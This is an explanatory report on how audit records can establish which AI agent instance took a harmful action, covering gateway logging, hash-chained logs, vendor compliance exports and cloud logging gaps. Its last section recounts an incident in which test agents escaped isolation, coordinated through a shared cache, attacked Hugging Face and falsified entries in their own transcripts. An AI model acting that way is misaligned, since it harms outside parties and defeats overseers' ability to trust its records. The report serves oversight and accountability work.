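A crash can interrupt the sequence at any point. If there is no intent entry, the gateway had not yet called the tool. If there is an intent entry but no outcome entry, the deletion may or may not have happened, and the company has to check the database. The gateway handles about 23 actions a second, so if each takes 0.8 seconds, as the deletion did, a crash leaves about 19 unresolved cases, all listed in the intent entries. If the gateway wrote only one entry per action, after the tool had finished, those 19 actions might have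 happened without leaving any entry.

When storage doesn't reply, the gateway should send the entry again with the same identifier, because the company can easily remove a duplicate later but can't restore a missing entry.

The gateway has to be outside the agent's control. In the scenario Chen and colleagues describe, the agent has all the developer's permissions for files, commands and the network. Such an agent could connect to the database directly, without creating an entry in the audit record. The example company's database should therefore accept deletions only from the gateway, and no machine that runs agents should have a copy of the password. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that monitoring of agents in operation must not rely on the agents' own reports.

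The outcome entry is only as accurate as the tool's response. If the sub-agent asked `delete_records` to remove one customer, but the tool removed two and returned a plain "success", the entries would name only the requested customer.

### The cost in delays and refused actions

Nian and colleagues measured the delay in Aegis, one of their own tools. Aegis intercepts a tool call before it executes, checks the arguments, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile was 14.7 and the 99th was 23.1. Two median delays would add about 17 milliseconds, or less than 0.1%, to the 24-second run in the example.

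These measurements cover extracting the arguments, a network round trip, classifying the call and checking it against policy. Waiting for storage to confirm an intent entry would probably add several milliseconds, especially if a second machine has to hold a copy. That delay would still be short compared with a model call.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the example company would have 24,000 false alarms a day. A gateway that only records calls would avoid these false alarms because it doesn't judge the calls.

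Refusing actions when the log is unavailable is likely to disrupt work more than the delay does. If the log is down for an hour, about 83,000 of the company's actions fail or have to wait. With ordinary telemetry, the agents would keep working during the same outage, but the company would lose the records of roughly 78,000 actions. Smaller failures also add up. If the database and the log are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, deletions are possible 99.8% of the time, which raises downtime from about 9 hours a year to 17.5.

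SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves this choice to the organisation. Its control AU-5 requires the organisation to alert named staff when audit logging fails, then take whatever further action it has chosen. NIST's examples include overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and no longer generating records. Optional additions to the control cover a full or partial shutdown, a limited mode of operation, and a second log. NIST's standard baselines require none of these additions, even for high-impact systems.

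| Response to a logging failure | What the company's agents can still do | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the oldest entries | Everything | Older evidence disappears, possibly including the deletion from 45 days ago |
| Stop recording | Everything | Actions during the failure have no entry |
| Shut down | Nothing | No gap |
| Limited operation | Search, read and draft, but not delete, pay or send | No gap in consequential actions |
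| Switch to a second log | Everything | No gap, if the gateway waits for the second log before it acts |

For most agents, the best approach seems to be a second log, with limited operation as the fallback. But some actions are too urgent to refuse. If an agent blocks fraudulent payments, stopping it for an hour could do more harm than running it for an hour without records, so the company might let it continue and note the period as a known gap.

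Failing closed also makes it harder to hide an action by overloading the log. A flood of entries would stop the agents' work, which people are likely to notice.

### Whether the entries contain enough

A complete audit record has an entry for every action, and each entry includes the details an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues measure this with five dimensions of auditability, each with two metrics.

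| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Coverage: share of relevant actions with an entry. Fidelity: average share of the required fields that these entries contain |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers. Total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with policy? | Share of policies that the record can decide. Time from a violation until the record is sufficient to detect it |
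| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility. Average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Strength of protection, from level 0 to level 3. Time needed to verify the record |

An execution counts as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the operator sets. The other three (detection time, average number of links and verification time) describe the quality of auditing and the resources it uses. The paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds.

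The two metrics for each dimension can differ widely. An action counts as covered if the record contains at least one field about it, so a log of only tool names could have 100% coverage. Similarly, a record that covers 90% of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

An average can also hide the fact that the most important field is missing. Suppose each entry should contain the time, the instance, the tool, the arguments and the result. In the example run, the email's entry has all five, but the deletion's entry lacks the arguments. Fidelity is 90%, because nine of the ten fields are present, yet the record does not identify the customer. A separate threshold for each field would be safer.

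A missing field can also prevent an auditor from checking a whole class of policies. The paper considers structural policies, which are rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A check can show that the action complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. Let F be the fields that a policy requires and S the steps whose entries could supply them. The paper proves that if at least one field in F is missing from all the entries for the steps in S, the policy is undecidable, because a decision requires every field in F to appear somewhere in those entries.

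Suppose the example company has 20 policies, six of which require a human's approval, and its log has no field for approvals. Even if the log has an entry for every action, an auditor can use it to check compliance with at most 14 of the 20 policies, or 70%.

The paper calls this "not a deep result", and the result depends on a strict reading of "required". If a policy allows deletions only with approval and only during working hours, a deletion at 3 a.m. violates it whether or not anyone approved. The approval field is therefore needed to show compliance but not to show this violation, so an auditor could decide some cases that are undecidable under the proposition.

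Even a record with every field may not reveal a mistake. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for auditing groups of agents and robots. It proves that if honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on recorded conduct can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. If a wrong search result led to the deletion, for example, the record would show a sub-agent that complied with its instructions.

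Aegis provides direct evidence for four of the five dimensions. The exception is responsibility attribution, because Aegis records the immediate caller and the session but not the full delegation chain. In the example, the chain for the deletion runs from the sub-agent to the parent agent to the employee. Recording only the caller captures one of these three links, so the deletion doesn't count as having a complete chain.

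Tallam would put the full chain in every record and have each party sign the authority it passes on. The example company could do something similar by sending delegations through the gateway too. When the parent agent starts a sub-agent, the gateway would write an entry and issue a credential tied to that entry. The credential would link the sub-agent's later requests to the parent and the employee.

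### Sequence numbers, hash chains and signatures

With delegations included, the example run produces five entries. The gateway numbers them and connects them with hashes. A hash is a short value that a program computes from some data, and with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same value. Each hash here covers the entry's number, its content and the previous entry's hash:

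h(n) = H(n, entry n, h(n − 1))

The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent agent, acting for the employee, starts the sub-agent | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Intent: the sub-agent asks to delete customer 4127 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Outcome: the deletion succeeded | a94b | 03d8 |
| 4 | Intent: the parent agent asks to send an email | 03d8 | e652 |
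| 5 | Outcome: the mail server accepted the email | e652 | 5bf0 |

If someone changes "4127" to "9033" in entry 2, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to entry 3, so the person has to recompute every later hash as well. The gateway prevents this by signing each hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a new one.

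Each column in the next table adds one protection to those on its left. In the last column, another organisation also holds a copy of the latest hash, 5bf0.

| What happens to the log | Numbers | Hash chain | Signatures | Outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 | Not detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone removes entry 2 | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
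| Someone removes entry 2, renumbers the rest and recomputes the hashes, without the key | Not detected | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone removes entries 4 and 5 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |
| Someone with the key rewrites the whole log | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |
| The gateway never enters the deletion | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

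Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Aegis reaches the highest. As the table shows, even a signed log can lose its most recent entries without detection, so an operator also needs the outside copy. How often to send one depends on how much loss the operator can accept. If every run had five entries, the example company would write about 58 a second. With copies sent a minute apart, someone with the key could rewrite up to 3,500 entries between them. Signing an existing log protects it only from that moment, because the signature can't rule out earlier changes.

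The example company would have 225 million entries after 45 days. To check that an early entry belongs to a simple hash chain, an auditor would have to recompute nearly all the later hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) solved this with a history tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. The number of hashes needed for a check grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so this log would need about 30. The paper's implementation handled more than 1,750 new events a second, about 30 times the company's rate.

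Nian and colleagues treat cryptographic logging, which predates their paper, as the foundation for their integrity dimension. Crosby and Wallach assume that a log's operator may be dishonest, and auditors challenge the operator to prove that particular events are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The guarantee covers only events that entered the log before the operator became dishonest. Crosby and Wallach also assume that the programs submitting events are trustworthy, so the scheme doesn't address a program that omits an event.

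A hash chain makes it harder to delete old data. If the company removes entries 1 and 2 when their retention period ends, it has to keep hash a94b so that an auditor can still check entries 3 to 5. Tallam notes that a company must either keep such proofs or accept a date before which nobody can verify the log. For personal data, the company could store the customer's number separately and put only a hash of it in the entry. It should add a secret random value before hashing, because anyone could otherwise hash every possible customer number until one matched.

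### Finding events that never entered the log

If a bug kept the gateway from recording the deletion, the log would contain only the delegation, the intent to send an email and its outcome. These three entries would have consecutive numbers, matching hashes and valid signatures, so detecting the omission would require information from outside the log.

References between records can help reveal missing ones. In Du and Chen's system, each message cites the messages it responds to, and recipients issue receipts. If a later message cites one that is absent from the record, the system lists it as missing. In the example, the email's intent entry could cite the deletion it confirms. But an action that no other record mentions would still go undetected. Du and Chen acknowledge that no auditor who relies on records can detect influence outside the recorded channel.

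A stronger check is to compare the log with records kept by the systems the agents act on. The database keeps its own list of changes. If it lists 10,000 deletions on one day and the gateway's log has intent entries for 9,990 of them, then 10 deletions bypassed the gateway, and coverage was 99.9%. The company would learn which customers were affected and when, but not which instances were responsible. Bank statements and mail server logs allow the same check for payments and emails. Some disclosures, such as a confidential file name in a web search, may not appear in any independent record.

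The company can also run test deletions on dummy accounts. If 1,000 tests by one route all produce entries, it can be 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 0.3% of actions by that route. But 0.3% of two million actions a day is 6,000. Lowering that limit to two a day would take about three million tests, and they would not cover routes that nobody had thought to test.

To clear a suspected instance, an investigator needs to know whether it took no action or its action went unrecorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that this may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run. The gateway could write a closing entry when an instance finishes, stating how many actions the instance requested. If the closing entry for instance 37 gives a count of two, and the log contains both actions and neither is a deletion, the investigator can rule out instance 37, provided it could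 not bypass the gateway.

### Whether audit is a kind of logging

Tallam distinguishes audit from logging because developers add ordinary log messages where they seem useful, with no guarantee that the messages are complete or unaltered. Tallam requires audit records to have a fixed structure, to be complete by construction and to reveal any alteration. An auditor with only some of the records must also be able to infer limits on what the system could have done.

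In Tallam's architecture, one component decides whether each action may proceed and creates a provisional record. The systems that carry out the decision add signed reports of what they did, and the finished record is then sealed. An action goes ahead only if every system that must approve it in advance has done so. An operator who wants complete records would also have to block each action until its provisional record has been stored.

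A reference implementation correctly bounded what had happened in all 1,000 synthetic workflows after some records were removed. The test started with complete records, so it doesn't measure how often a real system would fail to create a record.

Some software makers nevertheless use OpenTelemetry for audit records. Open Liberty's *Providing Liberty audit logs to OpenTelemetry using MicroProfile Telemetry 2.0* (2025) describes how a Java application server can export its security audit log along with its other logs, so that a company can manage them all with the same tools. Particular Software exports the audit trail of its message-handling product in a similar way. It logs denied requests as warnings and allowed ones at the lower "information" level, which makes it easy to set alerts for denials. But if an operator filtered by level to keep only warnings, the log would lose every permitted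 action, such as the wrongful deletion.

Another audit package built on OpenTelemetry, pkg.go.dev's *audit* (2026), counts records and failed transmissions, and it reports when its connection is degraded. Like the collector's counters, these totals don't show which records are missing.

In October 2024, the GitHub user mlenkeit (2024) proposed an OpenTelemetry working group on audit logging, with prototypes from the software company SAP. The proposal stated that providers must guarantee that audit logs are complete. According to ApeiroRA, the cloud project behind the work, these logs contain events such as failed logins, permission changes, access to sensitive information and changes to data.

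The discussion revealed two conflicts with OpenTelemetry's design. One reviewer suggested that an audit interface might need to raise an error when it receives invalid data. OpenTelemetry's interface never raises errors, so that a fault in telemetry can't stop an application, but a gateway that fails closed needs the opposite behaviour. The proposers had already left such a change out of their proposal. When they first raised audit logging on Slack, Ted Young, another contributor, told them that it would need a strong case and that many audit systems use ordinary loggers. The second conflict is that components in a collector can alter records as they pass through, which is useful for telemetry but unacceptable for evidence.

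On 30 October 2025, OpenTelemetry's Governance Committee declined to set up the group. It said that audit logging was within the project's scope but that it wanted to finish existing commitments first. It encouraged the proposers to continue independently, and maintainers of the collector then offered to work with them on reliable delivery.

The proposers' prototypes have moved closer to Tallam's position. *POC for go auditlog sdk* (MJarmo, 2025) presents an append-only log that stores entries in files before processing them. *Add initial audit logging pipeline (API, SDK, OTLP exporter, and autoconfigure)* (hilmarf, 2026) adds a separate audit interface for Java, with receipts for records and errors for failed deliveries, so a program could refuse to act until it has a receipt. Both were still unmerged proposals in the group's own copies of the code in May 2026.

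Tallam is right that labeling an ordinary log an audit record doesn't make it one, but the two can share formats and infrastructure. Tallam's design lets existing observability systems receive audit records, and its identifiers are meant to match those in traces. The example company could therefore keep the gateway's signed log as the record and send a copy through OpenTelemetry for searching and alerts. If the collector dropped an entry from the copy, the original would still be in the gateway's log.

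## What the audit logs of deployed agent products and cloud services leave out

A company that uses a vendor's agent product depends on the records the vendor provides. Anthropic provides two sources of records for sessions of Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work. One is an OpenTelemetry export, which sends events to the company's own collector as they happen. The other is the Compliance API, which lets customers on the Claude Enterprise plan retrieve session transcripts that Anthropic stores.

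### Two records of the same Cowork session

Suppose the employee at the example company had used Cowork for the account clean-up, with a connector (a link that lets the agent use an outside service) to the customer database. Cowork's OpenTelemetry export would contain events for the employee's prompt, the model requests, the permission decisions and the tool results. According to Anthropic, all events resulting from one prompt share an identifier. Each event also includes the user's email address and a session identifier. A tool result event also records whether the call succeeded, how long it took and how large the result was.

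In current versions of the desktop app, the export contains only metadata by default. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, an administrator has to set a device policy, `otlpContentCapture`, to include prompts, responses, tool inputs and other details such as the names of a connector and its tools. By default, the investigator would therefore learn that a tool call in the employee's session succeeded, but not whose records it deleted, and possibly not that it deleted anything.

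If the company has not set the policy, some older versions of the app send the content but switch to sending only metadata after an update. A company that relied on this content could lose it through a routine software update. The policy also has no effect on sessions that users start on the web or in the mobile app, which export only metadata.

Even with content capture on, Cowork shortens any string in a tool input that is longer than 512 characters and limits the whole input to about 4,000 characters. The exporter runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, so if the company restricts that machine's network traffic and doesn't allow its own collector, the machine drops the events without warning.

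For the Compliance API, Anthropic instead records local sessions, which run on a user's machine, on its own servers as the app's requests reach its models, according to its *Retrieve session transcripts*. A crash or a full queue on the user's machine can't remove data that has already arrived.

| | Cowork's OpenTelemetry export | Compliance API, local sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the record | The company's own storage | Anthropic's servers |
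| Prompts and responses | Only with content capture | Yes |
| Tool inputs | Only with content capture, up to about 4,000 characters | Up to 10,000 bytes by default, about 1 MiB on request |
| Tool results | Size and success | Text, with the same limits |
| Permission decisions | Yes | Not among the listed contents |
| Folders the user connected | Yes | No |
| Retention | The company decides | Six years by default |

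An investigator may need both the transcript and the OpenTelemetry export. If the company requires a person to approve deletions, the transcript would identify the customer, and the export would show whether the employee approved the call or a setting allowed it automatically. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* lists user and organisation identifiers as the fields the two records share, so matching a particular session may also require comparing times. Anthropic recommends the Compliance API for session content and warns in its current Cowork guidance that the OpenTelemetry export does not replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

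Of the two, only the export covered Cowork until August 2026. In March of that year, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. It told organisations that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated workloads. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a notice from February 2026, cites this gap as the most critical reason for keeping Cowork disabled for everyone at the university.

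According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, on 3 August the Compliance API began returning transcripts of Cowork sessions started on the web or mobile. On 11 August it began returning transcripts of local Cowork and Claude Code sessions. Both features were in beta until 26 August.

Anthropic captures local sessions only while a customer has the Compliance API turned on. If the example company enabled it the day after the deletion, the investigator would have no transcript 45 days later. Anthropic tells customers to turn it on before giving staff access to Claude, because nobody can add missed sessions to the record afterwards.

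### Sessions that leave no transcript

The Compliance API records how employees use Anthropic's apps. For software that a company builds on Claude models and runs with an API key (the credential a program uses to call them), it provides only administrative and resource events, not prompts or responses. If the example company's account agents worked this way, the API would return no transcript for any of their million runs a day.

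Whether the API includes a Claude Code session also depends on how the developer signs in. The API leaves out sessions that use a key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, and sessions that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also leaves out sessions that run in the cloud. Two developers using Claude Code on the same kind of laptop may therefore differ in whether their work leaves a transcript, and a developer who wanted to avoid the record could switch to a key.

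These exclusions limit which sessions the investigator can clear. If 100 sessions could have made the deletion and 30 of them ran through Bedrock, complete transcripts of the other 70 could clear at most those 70.

Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not keep a session's content, and the API's session list also omits the session, so the investigator might not even know to consider it. Organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, get local transcripts only for Cowork and Claude Code.

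A local transcript also covers only what passed between the app and Anthropic's models. Suppose Claude wrote a script that read 200 customer numbers from a file, deleted those customers' accounts and printed "done". The transcript would contain the script and the word "done", but if Claude never opened the file itself, the transcript would not identify any of the customers.

A cloud session can be hard to find even when its transcript exists. A scheduled Cowork task belongs to an agent, not to the employee who set it up, and the API omits its sessions when an investigator filters the list by user. A search for the employee's sessions would therefore miss a deletion that the employee had scheduled. The unfiltered list includes a field that identifies who initiated the run, but no field gives the task's name or schedule. The initiator field can be empty for Claude Tag sessions, though individual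 messages may still identify their sender.

### What a transcript omits

Transcripts of local sessions never include the model's reasoning, the tool definitions, or the system prompt, which contains the app's standing instructions to the model. These omissions matter little for identifying the session that made the deletion, but they make it harder to find out why.

For example, the system prompt might include a rule that accounts with the same surname and postcode are duplicates. The transcript would show the agent deleting an account on that basis, but not where the rule came from, so an investigator could easily blame the model for a mistake in its instructions. Without the agent's reasoning, the investigator would also struggle to tell whether it had misread the search results or noticed the difference and ignored it.

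The transcript can also make an instruction appear to come from the wrong person. Claude Code reads project instruction files from a repository, a folder that several developers may share, and these files appear in the transcript as ordinary user messages. The text of skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks, also appears this way when the app sends it as message content. If a colleague had written "delete duplicates without asking" in a project instruction file, the investigator might attribute the sentence to the employee who ran the session.

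Other messages have uncertain authors. When an app sends earlier replies back as part of the conversation history, Anthropic tries to match them to the responses it captured. It labels any it can't match as asserted by the client, meaning nobody has verified that Claude wrote them. Without this label, someone who altered the history could make it look as though the model had proposed the deletion.

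Anthropic's documented fields for a message in a local session include its role, model, time, content and origin, but no sub-agent identifier. A trace may therefore be better for separating a sub-agent's calls from its parent's.

The 10,000-byte limit on tool inputs and results applies to what the API returns by default, not to what Anthropic stores. In the earlier example of one call that deleted 1,000 customers' records, the default reply would include about 770 of the identifiers, and the investigator could get all 1,000 by repeating the request with a higher limit. The OpenTelemetry export shortens the list before sending it, so it would include only about 300, and the investigator could not recover the rest from it.

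### Four reasons for "not found"

An investigator who has a local session's identifier, perhaps from an old report, can request that session from the Compliance API. A "404 Not Found" reply has four possible causes and does not indicate which one applies.

| Cause | Could the session have made the deletion? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The session is in an organisation that the investigator's access key cannot read | Yes | A key with wider access |
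| The session does not exist | No | An earlier copy of the session list |
| Zero data retention is in effect | Yes | The organisation's retention arrangements |
| Every model call in the session has passed its retention period | Yes | The session's date and the retention setting |

Only one of the four explanations would clear the suspect. If a company had regularly saved the session list, an entry in an old copy would show that the session existed, that a key could read it and that zero data retention was not in effect at the time. Expiry would then be the most likely remaining explanation.

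The saved list could also have gaps. New sessions usually take a few minutes to become searchable, and Anthropic warns that a company can permanently miss one if it asks only for sessions active since its last request. The period each request covers should therefore overlap the previous one by a few minutes. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* notes that the list replies contain no total count or checksum to confirm that an export is complete. It recommends logging where each export started and ended and how many records it contained. This makes the export easier to check, but it cannot reveal a session that the API never captured.

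A message marked `not_captured` has no content available, but Anthropic may still have a record of it, because the label also covers content that Anthropic withholds under its data-handling policies. An investigator can't conclude from the label that the agent produced nothing at that point.

### How long Anthropic keeps the transcripts

Anthropic stores local transcripts for six years by default, far longer than the trace stores described earlier usually keep their data. An organisation can choose a different period of at least 30 days, but if it has the HIPAA settings enabled, the maximum is also 30 days. If the example company had chosen the minimum, the transcript would have expired before the customer complained on day 45.

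Each model call in a session expires separately, so a long session loses its beginning first. Suppose the company keeps transcripts for 50 days and the employee gave the instruction ten days before the agent carried out the deletion. If the complaint arrives 45 days after the deletion, the transcript still shows the deletion, but the instruction is 55 days old and has expired. The investigator can identify the session and its user but can no longer read what the user asked for.

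If a company shortens its retention period, the API immediately stops returning older activity. Lengthening the period later doesn't restore expired transcripts.

For cloud sessions, Anthropic sets no default retention period, but once a user deletes a Cowork session in the cloud, the API can no longer return it. An employee whose request caused harm could therefore remove the transcript before anyone complained. Claude Tag transcripts disappear when someone deletes the Slack channel they belong to. Anthropic advises customers who must keep such transcripts to export them as they go.

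A separate part of the Compliance API, the Activity Feed, keeps records of events such as logins, file uploads and administrative changes for six years, regardless of how long the customer has chosen to keep content. It contains no prompts or responses. The audit log that Anthropic lets organisation owners export directly covers the past 180 days and contains identifiers but no chat titles or content.

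### Microsoft's and OpenAI's audit records

Microsoft's audit record for its Copilot assistants contains almost the opposite. According to Microsoft, each entry describes an interaction, usually one prompt and its response, and includes identifiers for these messages but not their text. The entry also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, with the kind of access, any policy that blocked it, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the resource. It identifies the user, the agent and the agent's version.

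This would be particularly useful for investigating a disclosure like the email in Nian and colleagues' example. The Microsoft entry could show which document the agent had read beforehand, whereas an investigator using an Anthropic transcript would have to look for it among the tool calls. But the Microsoft entry alone would not show what the user had asked for.

An investigator who needs the text of the prompts and responses has to look beyond Microsoft's audit entries, because the text falls under separate retention policies. Microsoft keeps the audit entries for 180 days by default, so an entry from 45 days ago would normally still exist, but a company with a shorter policy for the text might already have deleted the text. The agent identifier in an entry also appears to refer to the agent that someone built, not to one running copy, so the investigator would have to identify the copy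 from the user, the time and the message identifiers.

Microsoft creates these entries automatically if an organisation has auditing turned on. For other companies' AI applications that the organisation hasn't deployed itself, logging costs extra and an administrator has to enable it. In August 2025, security researcher Zack Korman reported a flaw, since fixed, that had left some of Microsoft 365 Copilot's file accesses out of the automatic audit log.

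OpenAI's records for its coding agent, Codex, depend on how the user signs in, as Anthropic's do. OpenAI requires its own staff to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT, partly so that their activity appears in its compliance logs. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that sessions using an API key do not appear in exports from OpenAI's Compliance API. Automated jobs that build and test software often use such keys, so agents working unsupervised may be the least likely to appear in the record.

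Since December 2025, OpenAI has delivered these logs as files that cannot be changed, a stronger protection than Anthropic describes for its transcripts. But OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. The example company would need its own copy to investigate a complaint on day 45.

### Cloud events that are off by default

Comparing an agent's record with the logs of the systems it acts on can reveal missing entries only if those systems were recording at the time. Cloud providers record some events by default, but customers must turn on logging for others.

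CloudTrail, the log of calls to AWS services, separates management events from data events. Management events are operations on the resources themselves, such as creating a database table or changing who can use it. Data events are operations on what the resources contain, such as reading a file or deleting one item from a table. AWS records management events automatically and keeps them in a searchable history for 90 days. Customers have to turn on logging for data events, pay for it and choose how long to store the records.

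Google Cloud divides its logs in a similar way. Its Admin Activity logs cover changes to resource configurations. Customers can't turn them off, and Google keeps them for 400 days. Its Data Access logs cover reading configurations and reading or changing data. They are off by default, except for BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Google keeps them for 30 days unless the customer sets another period.

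| Agent action | AWS, by default | Google Cloud, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a whole DynamoDB table or Firestore database | Recorded | Recorded |
| Makes a storage bucket public | Recorded | Recorded |
| Deletes one customer's entry from the table or database | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Reads a confidential file in a storage bucket | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Overwrites or deletes that file | Not recorded | Not recorded |

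The division reflects consequences for the infrastructure. Deleting a table can bring down a service, and such operations are rare enough to record every time. Databases routinely delete single entries, though losing one can seriously harm a customer. Agents that manage accounts, handle documents or answer customers spend most of their time on routine operations like this. On AWS, even a call that starts an agent in Amazon Bedrock is a data event, so CloudTrail does not record it by default.

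Some deletions appear in neither part of these logs. An agent can delete data by sending a command in SQL, the standard database language, directly to a relational database. Because this command does not go through the cloud provider's own interface, the company has to turn on auditing in the database itself to record it.

If the example company had turned on the relevant logs before the deletion, the investigator could find out when it happened and which credential was used. But if all the company's agents shared one credential, the log entry would not identify which agent instance made the call. And on Google Cloud, with the default retention period, the entry would have expired 15 days before the customer complained.

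## Reconstructing who acted from incomplete records

Investigators who lack a complete record can sometimes combine several partial ones. They had to do this after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The agents were among tens of thousands working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software cache. They used these messages to organise several large joint projects, one of which grew into the attack.

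For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the board containing more than 70,000 messages and files.

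The message board and the transcripts each make up for a weakness in the other. A message on the board carries only a name that its writer chose, but a matching transcript shows which run wrote it. A message with no matching transcript is a sign that transcripts are missing, which the transcripts alone would not reveal.

### How OpenAI selected the transcripts

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To test this set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could find the writers of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. The true share was probably slightly higher,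 because the search missed some matches.

The investigators therefore had most of the attack's messages but only a minority of the runs behind them, which led to mistakes. For example, the word "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and they took it for a phase of a joint project. With more transcripts, they learned it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched all of the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July and selected those that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the prefix agents put on their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of about 1,200 agents probably comes from this search.

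A simple rule makes it easier to work out what is missing. This rule leaves out any agent that never used the board, and METR generally analysed only agents that had. The figure of 700 therefore counts board users who joined the attack and would not include an agent that attacked Hugging Face on its own.

Both records also came from OpenAI, the company under investigation. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that hosted it and could probably have deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed much but can't rule it out.

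### What "over 90%" and "well over 95%" measure

The investigators used the larger set to repeat their test on another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. For six, they found the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither.

Accounts of the investigation quote several similar percentages, which measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
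|---|---|
| At least 95% | Share of the agents' unsanctioned messages within the software cache system that were on the main board, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Well over 95% | Share of the board's activity that came from agents whose transcripts METR had |
| A bit over 90% | Share of the board's activity that those transcripts actually contained |
| Over 90% | Share of the 533 agents already active on the board that quickly joined the attack |

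The second and third figures differ because many transcripts were incomplete. Some stopped early, and in others a technical reset had returned the agent to an earlier state and erased what it had done since, though its messages stayed on the board. One agent later noticed messages that it had written but did not remember sending. METR used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of these agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with the message test.

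If 93 of 100 sampled messages match, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. One failure in 100 is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%, so "well over 95%" is a best estimate that the sample alone can't guarantee.

The test also measures messages rather than agents. On average, each agent posted about 50 messages, not counting files. If another 100 agents had posted only five each, they would have written less than 1% of the messages, and the sample would probably have included at most one of them. The investigators could then have known who wrote 99% of the messages and still have missed one agent in thirteen, which matters a great deal to someone trying to clear a suspect.

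### Rebuilding the time of each action

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 200, step 150 would be assigned 14:05, even if a single slow step had taken most of the ten minutes.

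The method was tested by hiding each known time in turn and estimating it from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These tests over-represent the easier parts of a transcript, because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, half at known times and half in between. The known times were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

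This is accurate enough to show the attack growing over several hours on 11 July, but often not to show which of two agents did something first. For one technique that spread across the board, at least three agents seem to have succeeded before the one whose version the others adopted. METR suggests that timestamp errors may be the reason.

### The group and the individual agents

The evidence about the group is strong. Two kinds of record both show that hundreds of agents worked together, that they moved from other projects to the attack within hours, and that activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs stopped at once. A few dozen mistakes about individual agents would not change these conclusions.

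Such mistakes are likely, because people did not read most of the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. This used roughly $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 a transcript. The model counted an agent as an attacker if the agent did anything clearly useful to the attack, including searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. The 700 therefore include agents with very different degrees of involvement.

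The analysis agents made errors that nobody noticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked on the analysis, was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so even a surviving transcript was not always a reliable record of what its agent did.

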